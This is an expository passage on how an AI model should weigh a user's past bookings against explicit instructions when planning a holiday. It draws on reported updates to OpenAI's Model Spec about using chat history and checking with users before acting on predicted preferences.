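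If the user has told the assistant to book ten days by the sea, the instruction is much better evidence than any curve fitted to old bookings. If the user has only asked for a good holiday, the instruction doesn't show whether they would want (7, 7), and the assistant needs other evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the Model Spec update adds guidance on using past chats and memories as context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that models should not overgeneralise from this history or let it override the details of a request. The assistant would therefore treat ten seaside bookings as evidence of the user's taste, but would not rule out every other holiday because of them.

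The document also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think more carefully, but not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. By Mowshowitz's account, a model should check with the user when it finds a new opportunity they might want.

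This guidance fits the case of (7, 7) well, although OpenAI did not write it with non-convex preferences in mind. An assistant that followed it would mention the offer of a split holiday and ask the user, rather than book it on the basis of a convex fit or hide it because the user had always gone to one place. But the guidance helps only if the assistant can detect its own uncertainty, which it won't do if its model of the user rules out a dislike of compromise. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the document.
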